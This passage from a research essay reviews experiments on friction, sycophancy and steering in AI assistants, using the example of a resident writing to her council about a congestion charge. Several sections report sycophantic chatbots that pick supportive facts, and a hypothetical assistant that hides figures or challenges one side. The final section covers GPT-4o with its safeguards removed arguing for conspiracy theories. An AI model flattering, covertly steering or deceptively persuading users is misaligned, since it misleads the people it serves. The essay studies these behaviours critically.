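People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those using the chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw random sets found it five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. Another version praised users and had no instructions about numbers, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the contradicting and confirming chatbots, though contradiction clearly lowered confidence. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming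 group, so the random group's confidence figure is less reliable.

The puzzle is abstract and had no stakes, but the result for the contradicting chatbot should interest designers of friction. The chatbot made people doubt their guesses, yet only about half as many of them found the rule as in the random group, possibly because a chatbot that always contradicts its user still chooses evidence based on the user's opinion. For example, the set 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps", which is also wrong.

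Knowing that an assistant flatters people may not be enough protection. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between an ideal Bayesian user and a chatbot that could state only true facts. In some replies the chatbot chose a fact at random, and in others it chose the fact that best supported what the user had just said. Even when it chose the most supportive fact only 10% of the time, users became 99% sure of something false more often than with an impartial chatbot.

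Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how much, went wrong less often. But when the chatbot flattered them in 20% or more of its replies, they still did worse than with an impartial one. These wary users were more vulnerable to a chatbot restricted to true facts than to one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because choosing among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces.

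Sycophancy has no slant of its own, because it favours whatever each user believes. A company that adds challenges to correct its assistant's sycophancy could therefore introduce a slant if those challenges fall mostly on one side.

### Making one choice tiresome

Friction can also favour a side without changing anyone's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "sludge", a term Sunstein uses, as deliberately making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from choosing it. Suppose an assistant makes opponents of the charge confirm their address, pick a category from a long menu and scroll through a notice before it will draft their letter. If 5% give up at each step, 1,000 opponents will produce only 857 letters. The 143 who gave up are just as opposed as before, so a survey of their beliefs would not detect the effect.

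B's question is different because it gives people something to think about, and those who stop writing may have changed their minds. But a question can also deter people by demanding effort. If B required a 200-word answer, some opponents would reconsider and others would just close the window, and the council would see the same drop in letters either way.

A tiresome step isn't sludge if it is necessary for the purpose it serves. For example, the council may have to know which street Lena lives on before it can reply to her. But a step can be sludge even when it treats both sides alike. A council that wanted fewer letters of any kind could make everyone scroll through the notice.

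### When one side deserves more scrutiny

Challenging both sides equally isn't always right. If Lena writes that the charge will be £50 a day and the published figure is £5, the assistant should question her figure, but it doesn't have to invent an objection for a supporter who got the figure right. More generally, equal challenges seem perverse when one side of a question has much better evidence.

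The 70% model partly supports this. Suppose the assistant's maker has good evidence that yes is 90% likely to be true. Telling only the people who said no to look again then raises accuracy from 70% to 86.8%. But if the maker is wrong and yes is only 10% likely, accuracy falls to 53.2%. The gain in the first case equals the loss in the second, so whether the challenges help depends on how good the maker's evidence is. If it is good, showing it to users would work better, because they could all answer yes and be right 90% of the time.

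In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly defends unequal scrutiny more generally. People tend to examine evidence against their views more closely than evidence for them, and Kelly thinks this can be reasonable. Scientists, for example, spend more effort on results that clash with an accepted theory than on results that fit it. A flaw in an argument is real even if you found it only because you disliked the conclusion. Likewise, a sound objection to Lena's letter is still sound if supporters never face one.

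However, Kelly thinks that people who learn their evidence is skewed have to correct for it. Suppose you are my only source of information about Leopold, and you pass on everything bad about him and nothing good. I can reasonably think badly of Leopold until I find out what you are doing, but then I should adjust my opinion. Similarly, the confidence of supporters who use B may be reasonable until they learn that B spared them a challenge, after which they should be less confident.

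Kelly also rejects the idea that a justified belief entitles people to discount evidence against it, because their conclusions would then depend on which evidence they saw first. A maker who read two favorable studies of congestion charges and then built an assistant to challenge only opponents might have built one to challenge only supporters if those first two studies had been unfavorable.

Some evidence supports scrutinising both sides. Dorst cites experiments in which people told to be unbiased still read mixed evidence as support for what they already believed, while people whose instructions got them to examine both sides equally did not.

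Unequal friction is easiest to justify when it comes from a rule about errors instead of conclusions. For example, an assistant could question every figure that differs from the council's published one. If 30 in 100 opponents and 10 in 100 supporters get the daily fee wrong, opponents will be challenged three times as often. But a supporter who made Lena's mistake would get the same challenge, and both people could check the figure.

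Unequal stakes can also justify a one-sided challenge. Software often asks people to confirm that they want to delete a file, but not that they want to save it, because deleting is harder to undo. This reason barely applies to B, since Lena can send the council a second letter.

A rule for challenging people because of their conclusion needs much stronger support. The maker would need good evidence for the favoured side and should let users see it. Such evidence might exist for the claim that charges cut traffic, but it could only partly settle whether this charge is fair. The evidence also can't come from the assistant's own users. In the model, 71% of them say yes after the one-sided challenge, and a maker who took that as a sign that yes is probably right would be using the challenge's effect to justify the challenge.

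## What friction does to the thinking of people who use AI at work

Researchers have tested friction mostly on people doing office tasks with an AI, such as writing a brief or checking a draft. The friction usually challenges what the AI has produced, whereas Assistant B challenges what Lena believes. These experiments are therefore better at showing whether friction improves thinking than whether it steers people. Some experiments measure how well people judge or write, others measure how much they rely on the AI, and a few mainly record how hard people feel they are thinking.

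### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes users reason before they can accept an AI's suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt experts who might otherwise act on a first impression. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People often took an AI's explanation of its advice as a sign of competence, so explanations helped them spot bad advice less than designers had hoped. Forcing functions reduced overreliance (accepting wrong suggestions) more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

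Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer output, where users must check a whole plan instead of one recommendation. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the step assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

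One group had to say what the AI was assuming at some point in its plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and significantly less often than people who imagined a step failing. But they didn't differ significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that looking for assumptions is better than no friction.

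A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the four groups' accuracy in exactly the reverse order of the raw figures. It put the assumptions group last, significantly below the control group. It also reversed which tasks people did better on. Both reversals would happen if the analysis had counted right answers as wrong, in which case it would favour the assumptions exercise. Until the researchers clear this up, the benefit remains unproven.

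Overall workload didn't differ between the groups, although people found the double exercise more mentally demanding than the assumptions exercise alone. They also rated the double exercise as the most helpful, yet it didn't significantly reduce overreliance, so people's sense of how helpful friction is evidently doesn't reliably predict its effects.

The design still helps us think about steering. Because Ghosh and colleagues knew which plans were faulty, they could count how often people accepted faulty work and how often they rejected sound work. An exercise that only made people suspicious of the AI would lead them to reject more of both kinds of work, which is directional pull, while one that improved their judgment would reduce both mistakes, which is a truth-tracking gain. The assumptions group made both mistakes least often, though its lower rate of rejecting sound work wasn't significantly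 different. The researchers also counted how many people changed their readiness ratings, but didn't separate increases from decreases.

### The AI as provocateur

Advait Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher who worked on that comparison, has proposed that AI should sometimes act as a provocateur as well as an assistant. It would suggest how to do a task and also criticise its own suggestions by pointing out risks, biases and alternatives.

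The proposal responds to factual errors and also to "mechanised convergence", Sarkar's term for the tendency of people who use generative AI to produce similar work. If every manager in a company asks the same AI how to shortlist job applicants and accepts its criteria, the managers will have stopped deciding for themselves what they want in a colleague, even if none of the criteria are wrong.

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people each make one shortlist, either of charities applying for local grants or of films for a family evening. An AI suggested criteria and ranked the options by the criteria each person applied. Half the participants also saw a one- or two-sentence critique under each criterion. For example, if the AI suggested favouring charities with specific proposals, the critique might warn that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

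The main evidence is qualitative. The researchers concluded from interviews and what people said while working that the critiques prompted critical thinking, including people's thinking about their own thinking. How people experienced a critique depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their expertise, whether they could act on the critique, and how responsible they felt for the result. The critiques also required extra reading and thought, which conflicted with people's wish to finish quickly.

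None of the quantitative comparisons was significant, including those from questionnaires about reflection and trust. With 12 people in each group, only a large effect would have reached significance. Drosos and colleagues also acknowledge that their commitment to critical thinking could bias how they read the interviews, and say they discarded many themes for this reason. The experiment offers some evidence that provocations make people think about a decision, but it didn't test whether they decide better, because the tasks had no correct answers.

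The study included a rough check for steering, although the researchers were looking for mechanised convergence. They compared the final shortlists on a scale where 1 means identical. For charities, median similarity was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without them. For films, it was 0.55 with critiques and 0.77 without them. Everyone in the critique group started with the same critiques for a given task, so if these had pushed people toward one answer, their lists should have been more alike. They were less alike, though not significantly so. Even a clear difference would not have ruled out steering, because a critique could lead everyone to drop the same charity while they still disagreed about the rest.

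### Engagement or just delay

Friction takes time, so its benefits might come from the pause itself rather than from what people do during it. *Who Thinks First?*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment designed to separate the two. In it, 398 people wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using two summaries of evidence in favour and two of evidence against.

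Some participants wrote alone, and others had an ordinary chatbot that would write text for them from the start. A third group used "Engage-to-Unlock", in which a chatbot could guide them from the start but would write text for them only after an AI classifier detected a position and at least one argument for it in their draft.

The fourth group had the same two kinds of help, but a timer unlocked the writing help. The researchers matched each person with someone from the Engage-to-Unlock group and gave both of them the writing help after the same number of minutes, whatever the person in the fourth group had written by then. If engagement itself matters, people who earned the help should do better than people who got it at the same time without earning it.

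Everyone then judged, without AI help, eight short AI-written passages about the same evidence. Four of them misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by engagement | Unlocked by timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Average time writing | 23.3 minutes | 28.0 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Messages sent to the AI | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
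| Share of essay matching the AI's text word for word | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Average time judging passages | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 20.3 minutes |
| Flawed passages spotted and correctly diagnosed | 38% | 44% | 45% |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, Engage-to-Unlock led people to write for longer, copy less and judge the passages faster, in about the same total time. But the timer reduced copying just as much. The engagement requirement's only additional effects were more messages and faster judging.

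It didn't make people's judgments more accurate. Accuracy across all eight passages was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences, and the differences in the last row of the table aren't significant either. Among the flaws that people spotted, the Engage-to-Unlock group named the right kind of flaw 90% of the time, against 78% for the ordinary chatbot. That difference is real, but the percentages leave out every flaw people missed. In this test of reasoning, people worked faster but didn't reason better. They also relied less on the AI's text, which the delay could explain.

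The comparison with the timer group has weaknesses. The researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members never received the writing help. Some finished before it was due, some were matched with a person who never unlocked it, and a software fault stopped it from reaching 14 others. The guiding chatbot was also there throughout, so nobody in this group simply waited. Still, the timer separated delay from engagement for most of the 60 people who got the help, since 38 of them hadn't yet written both a position and an argument, including 16 who hadn't written anything.

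The Engage-to-Unlock group reported more effort than people with the ordinary chatbot (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more frustration. Nine of its members never met the requirement.

A less obvious drawback is that the requirement may make people's thinking more one-sided. People had to give an argument for their position to unlock the writing help, but they didn't have to consider an objection. Their essays contained significantly fewer counterclaims than essays written with the ordinary chatbot, though this may be because the ordinary chatbot supplied more counterclaims itself. But if the requirement encouraged people to defend their first idea, it could do the same to Lena, who would have to argue against the congestion charge before getting help with her letter. Supporters would have to argue for it, so both sides would face the same friction, and both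 might become more entrenched.

### What remains when the friction stops

In another October 2026 experiment, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues tested whether the effects last once the friction is removed (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*). With an AI, 297 Americans wrote two briefs, one on whether a city should give its staff a four-day week and one on introducing hybrid work at a large client. For whichever brief they wrote first, about half used a metacognitive scaffold, which is support that helps people plan and monitor their own thinking. Before they drafted anything, it prompted them to specify the message, the reader and what the reader should do, and then offered ways to analyse the problem and issues to consider. Everyone wrote the second brief with an ordinary chat interface.

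An AI judge calibrated on human ratings scored the briefs from 1 to 4 with their formatting removed. The scaffold group scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second, both small effects. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs scored the scaffold group more than 0.4 points higher both times. But they saw the formatting, and the scaffolded briefs had more headings, which may have raised their scores.

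An AI that gets fuller instructions may write a better brief even if the person's reasoning hasn't improved, so the instructions are more direct evidence about the person. On the second brief, people who had used the scaffold stated their goals more clearly and divided the task up better, scoring 14.4 out of 39 against 11.1. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, this looks more like a boost than a nudge, because the behaviour continued after the scaffold was gone. But it only had to last until the next task in the same session. And 40% of all participants started the second brief by pasting in much of the task's wording, despite a bonus for the best work.

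Three days later, Kewenig and colleagues asked people what they had written about. In the scaffold group, 65% could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, and the gap was similar for the second brief. Only 159 people answered, and naming a brief's topic doesn't show that someone remembers its argument.

The scaffold group spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the other group. They also found it more demanding, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful. The extra burden had largely disappeared by the second brief. People choosing between the two versions based only on how they felt to use would probably have picked the one they learned less from.

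In Chen and Gero's experiment, published in August 2026, all six friction chatbots, not just the Socratic one, gave people a stronger sense of owning their text. But people felt even more ownership, and remembered more, when they wrote without any AI. Average recall was 0.88 out of 1 for writing alone, against 0.78 for the Socratic chatbot. Writing alone was also faster on average than using any of the friction chatbots. The researchers didn't score the paragraphs for quality or reasoning, so we can't tell what people gained from the extra time they spent with the AI.

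One of the six asked people to draft their own answer before it replied, similar to the engagement requirement in *Who Thinks First?*. It was the only one that didn't significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea and then adopted the full text the AI produced from it. Asking users for an initial idea may do little if they can then accept the AI's text without further thought.

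Some people also avoided the friction. Another of the chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words, so one participant padded short requests with repeated letters, and another pasted in text the AI had written earlier. A company that measured engagement by prompt length would have counted both participants as engaged.

### Which way opinions moved

None of these recent workplace experiments measured people's opinions on a disputed question before and after the friction, so none can show whether the friction moved them toward one side. They were designed to answer other questions. Li and colleagues did compare the direction of change in their study of reflection before group discussion, and persuasion experiments routinely do the same.

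Two of them could still provide some evidence, because their participants wrote about the four-day week. Researchers could count how many essays recommended it with and without friction. A difference wouldn't prove that the friction steered people, since it might have helped them notice good reasons on one side, but it would be a reason to examine what the friction showed them. For example, an AI generated the scaffold's list of issues to consider, and a one-sided list could tilt a brief just as one-sided questions could.

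### Making people less sure of themselves

Friction can also change how firmly people hold a belief without changing the belief. In a 2026 experiment, reflective dialogue with an AI raised people's intellectual humility, roughly their willingness to accept that they might be wrong. This seems like the safest kind of help because it doesn't favour any conclusion. With more humility, Lena could still oppose the charge but might listen more carefully to someone who supports it.

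But greater humility is a change of attitude, and doesn't by itself show better reasoning or less reliance on the AI. Suppose Lena is 90% sure that the charge will hurt the shops, and people with her evidence are right about such things 70% of the time. A conversation that lowers her confidence to 70% improves her judgment, but one that lowered it from 70% to 50% would make her judgment worse. A questionnaire might show the same increase in humility in both cases.

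In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were less likely to revise their ratings of the AI's work. This may have been because they looked more carefully the first time, so counting how many people change their minds wouldn't show whether friction improves their thinking.

It also matters whether the new doubt extends to the assistant. The assumptions exercise prompts people to question the AI's work, while a conversation about the limits of Lena's knowledge prompts her to question herself. If she trusts herself less but the assistant just as much, she will probably rely on it more. Researchers could test this by having the assistant give bad advice after the conversation and counting how many people take it.

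Making everyone doubt their views equally can still favour one side. If most of the residents who care barely enough to write to the council are supporters, then making everyone less sure of their views will lead more supporters than opponents not to write.

So making someone humbler is a form of influence, and whether it helps depends on how it happens. If Lena becomes less sure because she realises that she has no figures for shop takings, she has considered something relevant and knows what to look up. But she learns nothing about the charge if she becomes less sure only because a chatbot kept asking whether she might be wrong.

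## What AI tutors show about withholding answers

A maths tutor who withholds an answer is still steering the student towards a conclusion the tutor chose in advance, but few people object. Researchers have tested AI tutors in large randomised trials, some of which ended with an exam, so teaching is a good setting for examining whether withholding answers helps people think. Most of what makes steering acceptable in teaching is missing when Lena asks about the congestion charge.

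### How a Socratic tutor works

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases conversations between American middle-school students and Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. In one, a student has given 48 as the area of a triangle. The first three steps below come from Khanmigo's replies, and the last two are what a good tutor would do next.

1. **Diagnose the error.** Khanmigo asks how the student got 48. The student replies "6 x 8", which is the area of a rectangle.
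2. **Choose a hint.** Khanmigo says this is a great start and asks what to do next for a triangle. If that didn't help, it could ask how many of these triangles would fit in the rectangle.
3. **Withhold the answer.** Khanmigo doesn't say "halve it" or "24", so the student has to work that out.
4. **Check the reply.** The student might say 24 after a lucky guess, so the tutor asks why halving works. If the student says "idk", the tutor gives a more specific hint.
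5. **Withdraw help.** The tutor waits longer before offering a hint on the next triangle, and stops once the student can manage alone.

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. Google's equivalent is Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini assistant. Ghahramani (2026) writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that Google tuned it to prioritize building understanding over giving direct answers.

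### How much the tutors asked

Three randomised trials published in 2026 compared students who had an AI tutor with students who didn't. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers schools in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, came out in October and covers a large American university.

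| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| AI tutor | Guided Learning in half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Khanmigo alongside Khan Academy exercises, in daily remedial sessions over two years | A GPT-4o study assistant that used course materials, for one semester |
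| What researchers randomised | Classrooms | Grades within each school | Instructors |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other maths software | Similar courses without the assistant |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 on a maths test, per school year | −0.37 in final grades, among sections of the same course |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, though the 95% confidence interval for the effect size runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Guided Learning posed questions to help students along in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%, according to Google, which used another Gemini model to do the counting.

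But the comparison classes had no AI, so we can't tell whether questions worked better than explanations would have. The Gemini lessons also differed in other ways. Teachers wrote starter prompts, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed what they had learned. Google considers the teachers' role essential. Google couldn't link conversations to individual test scores because students shared devices.

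Students who started with stronger maths skills gained more from Guided Learning. This might be because students need some knowledge before guiding questions can help them, but Google suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills also matter.

Ghahramani reports that the share of students' queries aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, while requests for solutions fell from 25% to 10%. He takes this as proof that students wanted to understand. They may also have learned that asking Gemini for the solution didn't work.

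In Tennessee, the tutor, Khanmigo, withheld answers, but students seldom messaged it, so it had few chances to ask them questions. In the second year, 96% of students messaged it at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, which might show minimal effort or might be what a Socratic tutor asks for. One student, in Oreopoulos and Low's paraphrase, told Khanmigo to give the answer because there was no point redoing a question they had already got wrong.

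The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy exercises without an AI tutor. *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, by Khan Academy's founder Sal Khan, emphasises the larger estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation, but that estimate also combines the effects of the exercises and the tutor. In January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. Designers who add friction to AI assistants are likely to face the same problem, because people can ignore a question even when it is already on the screen.

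The university trial provides less evidence about withholding answers, because instructors could set the assistant either to teach directly or to act as a tutor. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Students with access to the assistant participated 0.90 standard deviations less in online course activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes. Liu and colleagues worry that the assistant replaced some of this work.

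The fall in grades is less certain than the fall in participation. Grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, but this result did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and there were only 30 instructors. Course grades can also depend on participation, so they measure what students know less directly than a separate exam would.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a more positive result from a trial with 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and students learned more, with no change in engagement. The tools varied widely, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of questioning either.

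### Questions compared with answers

The most useful comparison comes from an earlier trial in Turkey, described in Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. Researchers divided nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 into three groups. One used "GPT Base", which gave away answers much as ordinary ChatGPT would. Another used "GPT Tutor", which was instructed to help students find the answer themselves. The third had no AI tutor.

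Bastani and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Oreopoulos and Low, found that students who used a version of the AI that gave answers solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without AI. Students who used the tutoring version did not do worse on the exam.

This is good evidence that giving answers during practice can harm learning, and that giving the tutor different instructions can prevent that harm. But preventing harm is a weaker result than teaching students more than they would have learned without AI. GPT Tutor's prompts were also generally more advanced, so withholding answers may not have been all that helped.

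Making students work alone before they get help can lead them to learn less. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam with a financial incentive. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and others could use it only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the textbook alone. However, students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. The restriction delayed all help, unlike a tutor that is available but won't give answers. Still, the result is a reason for designers not to assume that effort before help is always good for people.

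Help can also improve the next answer without teaching much that lasts. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students using a maths practice program. Some got AI help, while others had only the program's usual support. After a mistake, students with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a test a week later, the most encouraging gains were only marginally significant, and they appeared when the program also made students master an exercise before moving on.

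Students can also learn to use an ordinary assistant as a tutor. In a field experiment by Gallegos, university students received guidance on how to learn with their course's AI assistant. Their conversations became more like tutoring, and their final exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations. This resembles letting Lena ask for a challenge herself, except that these students knew what the exam would cover and wanted to pass it.

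### Questions about arguments

Most of these trials covered subjects with right answers, unlike a letter about a congestion charge. Research on arguments is closer to that case, but there is less of it. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when AI feedback took the form of questions than when it explained the flaw directly.

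Suppose someone writes, "Two cafés closed after the charge began, so the charge drove them out." An assistant could explain that cafés close for many reasons, or it could ask, "Could anything else have closed them?" The question nearly gives the answer away, as Socrates' question about the diagonal did, but the person can still think of another cause for themselves and see that the conclusion doesn't follow. They would still have to find out whether the charge closed the cafés.

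Favero and colleagues built MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot that helps secondary-school students improve argumentative essays:

1. A language model labels each part of the essay's argument as strong or weak. It also rates the reasoning, the presentation and the treatment of opposing views.
2. The system writes eight questions about the weaknesses and selects one.
3. In "Think" mode, it questions the student about that weakness without supplying an answer or a sample argument.
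4. In "Write" mode, it helps the student plan a revision but doesn't suggest any wording.
5. When the student resubmits the essay, the system compares the two versions and starts again.

MAIKE continually estimates what the student understands and adapts its questions accordingly. But it moves on from "Think" or "Write" mode when the student chooses to, or after five turns, whether or not the student's reasoning has improved.

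In a study published in November 2026, 65 students at four Swiss schools wrote about whether using AI changes what it means to learn. About half used MAIKE, and the others used a simpler chatbot. Both ran on the same underlying model and were instructed not to provide answers or essay text. Students discussed the argument itself in 56% of their messages to MAIKE and 44% of those to the simpler chatbot, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. These percentages include messages in which students took up an idea from the chatbot, so they don't necessarily show independent thinking.

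About 40% of students improved their essay scores. Gains were larger among students who more often went from discussing an idea to revising the essay, but those students may have been more capable or motivated to begin with. Both chatbots withheld answers, so the study tests MAIKE's way of choosing questions and can't show whether withholding helps. Favero and colleagues also cite Namaziandost and Teng, who found larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation with a Socratic agent than with a generic chatbot or no AI.

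### What makes a tutor's steering acceptable

Nobody accuses Khanmigo of manipulating students into believing that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height. This is partly because the claim is true, but Assistant C's designers also believed they were right when they hid the shop figure. Students are protected because they and other people can find out if the tutor is wrong.

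In maths, a student can usually check the answer without relying on the tutor. For example, they can cut a paper rectangle along the diagonal and see that the two triangles are equal. Lena can check the daily fee, but not whether it is fair.

Students also have an agreed curriculum. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini to teach topics such as fractions and area, which were already in the national curriculum. The town has no such agreement about what Lena should conclude, because it is still arguing about the charge. Both sides might agree that residents should know how to read a traffic survey, and an assistant could teach that without favouring either. But if it used the survey to lead her toward supporting the charge, it would be teaching one side's conclusion as if both had agreed on it.

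Students also expect a tutor to know the answer and hold it back so that they can practise. But Lena is using a writing assistant, so if it asks how quieter streets would affect residents, she may assume it needs the information for her letter. A clearly labelled "Challenge me" mode would correct that assumption, but the label wouldn't tell her whether the questions were leading toward a particular conclusion.

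Finally, someone other than the tutor can test the student. In Sierra Leone, a separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. If Guided Learning had taught a faulty method, the scores could have revealed it. Nobody will test Lena on the congestion charge. If the assistant's maker measures success by how many opponents change their minds, the maker is in effect both writing the test and scoring it.

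So only part of the first condition clearly holds for Lena. Better labelling could partly restore the known role, but the missing curriculum and exam are harder to replace, because any substitute would have to be acceptable to people who disagree about the charge.

A writing class is an intermediate case. The question MAIKE's students wrote about has no agreed answer, but teachers broadly agree on what makes an argument good. Two teachers scored the essays without knowing which chatbot each student had used. A tutor can therefore help students argue better and let them reach their own conclusions. An assistant could try to do the same for Lena by asking her to support a claim or answer an obvious objection.

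Even this could favour one side. MAIKE's questions depend on which claims its model labels as weak, and students never see the labels. If a similar model labelled claims as weak more readily in arguments against the charge, opponents would face more questions than supporters whose arguments were no better. Lena couldn't detect this selective friction from her own letter. If the assistant showed her which claims it had labelled as weak and why, she could at least dispute the labels.

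The main reason for withholding answers is also weaker in Lena's case. A tutor holds back the area of a triangle so that the student can work out the next one alone. Lena isn't practising for anything when she asks how much revenue the council expects, so making her guess the figure would teach her very little.

An assistant can ask questions without holding back facts. *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (Cao, Shigyo and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that gives a preliminary answer and then offers four follow-up questions. In an experiment with 36 people, the chatbot led to more engaging conversations and a wider range of perspectives than a baseline system. Lena could get the revenue figure first, then questions about who would pay it and what the council would spend it on. The assistant would still choose the questions, but she would have the figure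 whichever ones she answered.

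## What persuasion experiments show about how AI changes minds

Researchers who study AI persuasion can control what an assistant is trying to do, even though no exam can show whether an assistant helped Lena by changing her mind. They give a chatbot a conclusion to argue for and measure people's beliefs before and after the conversation. Because the chatbot is deliberately steering people, the experiments show how far steering moves them and whether it works better when the conclusion is true.

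### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of this research follows *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which believers in a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had failed because the evidence wasn't convincing or specific enough, so their chatbot tailored its evidence to each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

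In June 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the study's data. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes screening rules that differed between the paper and the published analysis, and rows that a coding error had added to the public dataset. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, and the reduction in conspiracy belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments.

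Members of the same group have since used the method to reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are among the oldest (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*), and in new conspiracy theories as they unfolded (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*). In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that the effect depends on facts and arguments.

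In these experiments the AI argued only against the theories, so the results can't show whether people gave up false beliefs because the evidence was good or whether bad evidence would have worked just as well.

### The same method used to mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the person rated their belief again. The table shows the average change in three of the four experiments.

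| Model | People | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, allowed to lie | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, allowed to lie | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When GPT-4o could lie, it raised belief in a theory about as much as it lowered belief. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. So if a coin toss had decided which side the AI argued, the model without safeguards would have moved people an average of about 13 points toward that side, but no closer to the truth.

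With the safeguards removed, people also rated the AI's arguments slightly higher when it promoted the theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it debunked it (3.84). They found the promoting AI more informative, less adversarial and about as unbiased. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. A company that chose between the two chatbots by user ratings would therefore choose the one that misled people. One likely reason for the higher ratings is that people had picked theories they half believed, so the AI supported their judgment when it promoted the theory and challenged it when it debunked the theory.

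Requiring accuracy cut the promoter's effect by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the AI didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, although few of its claims were clearly false.

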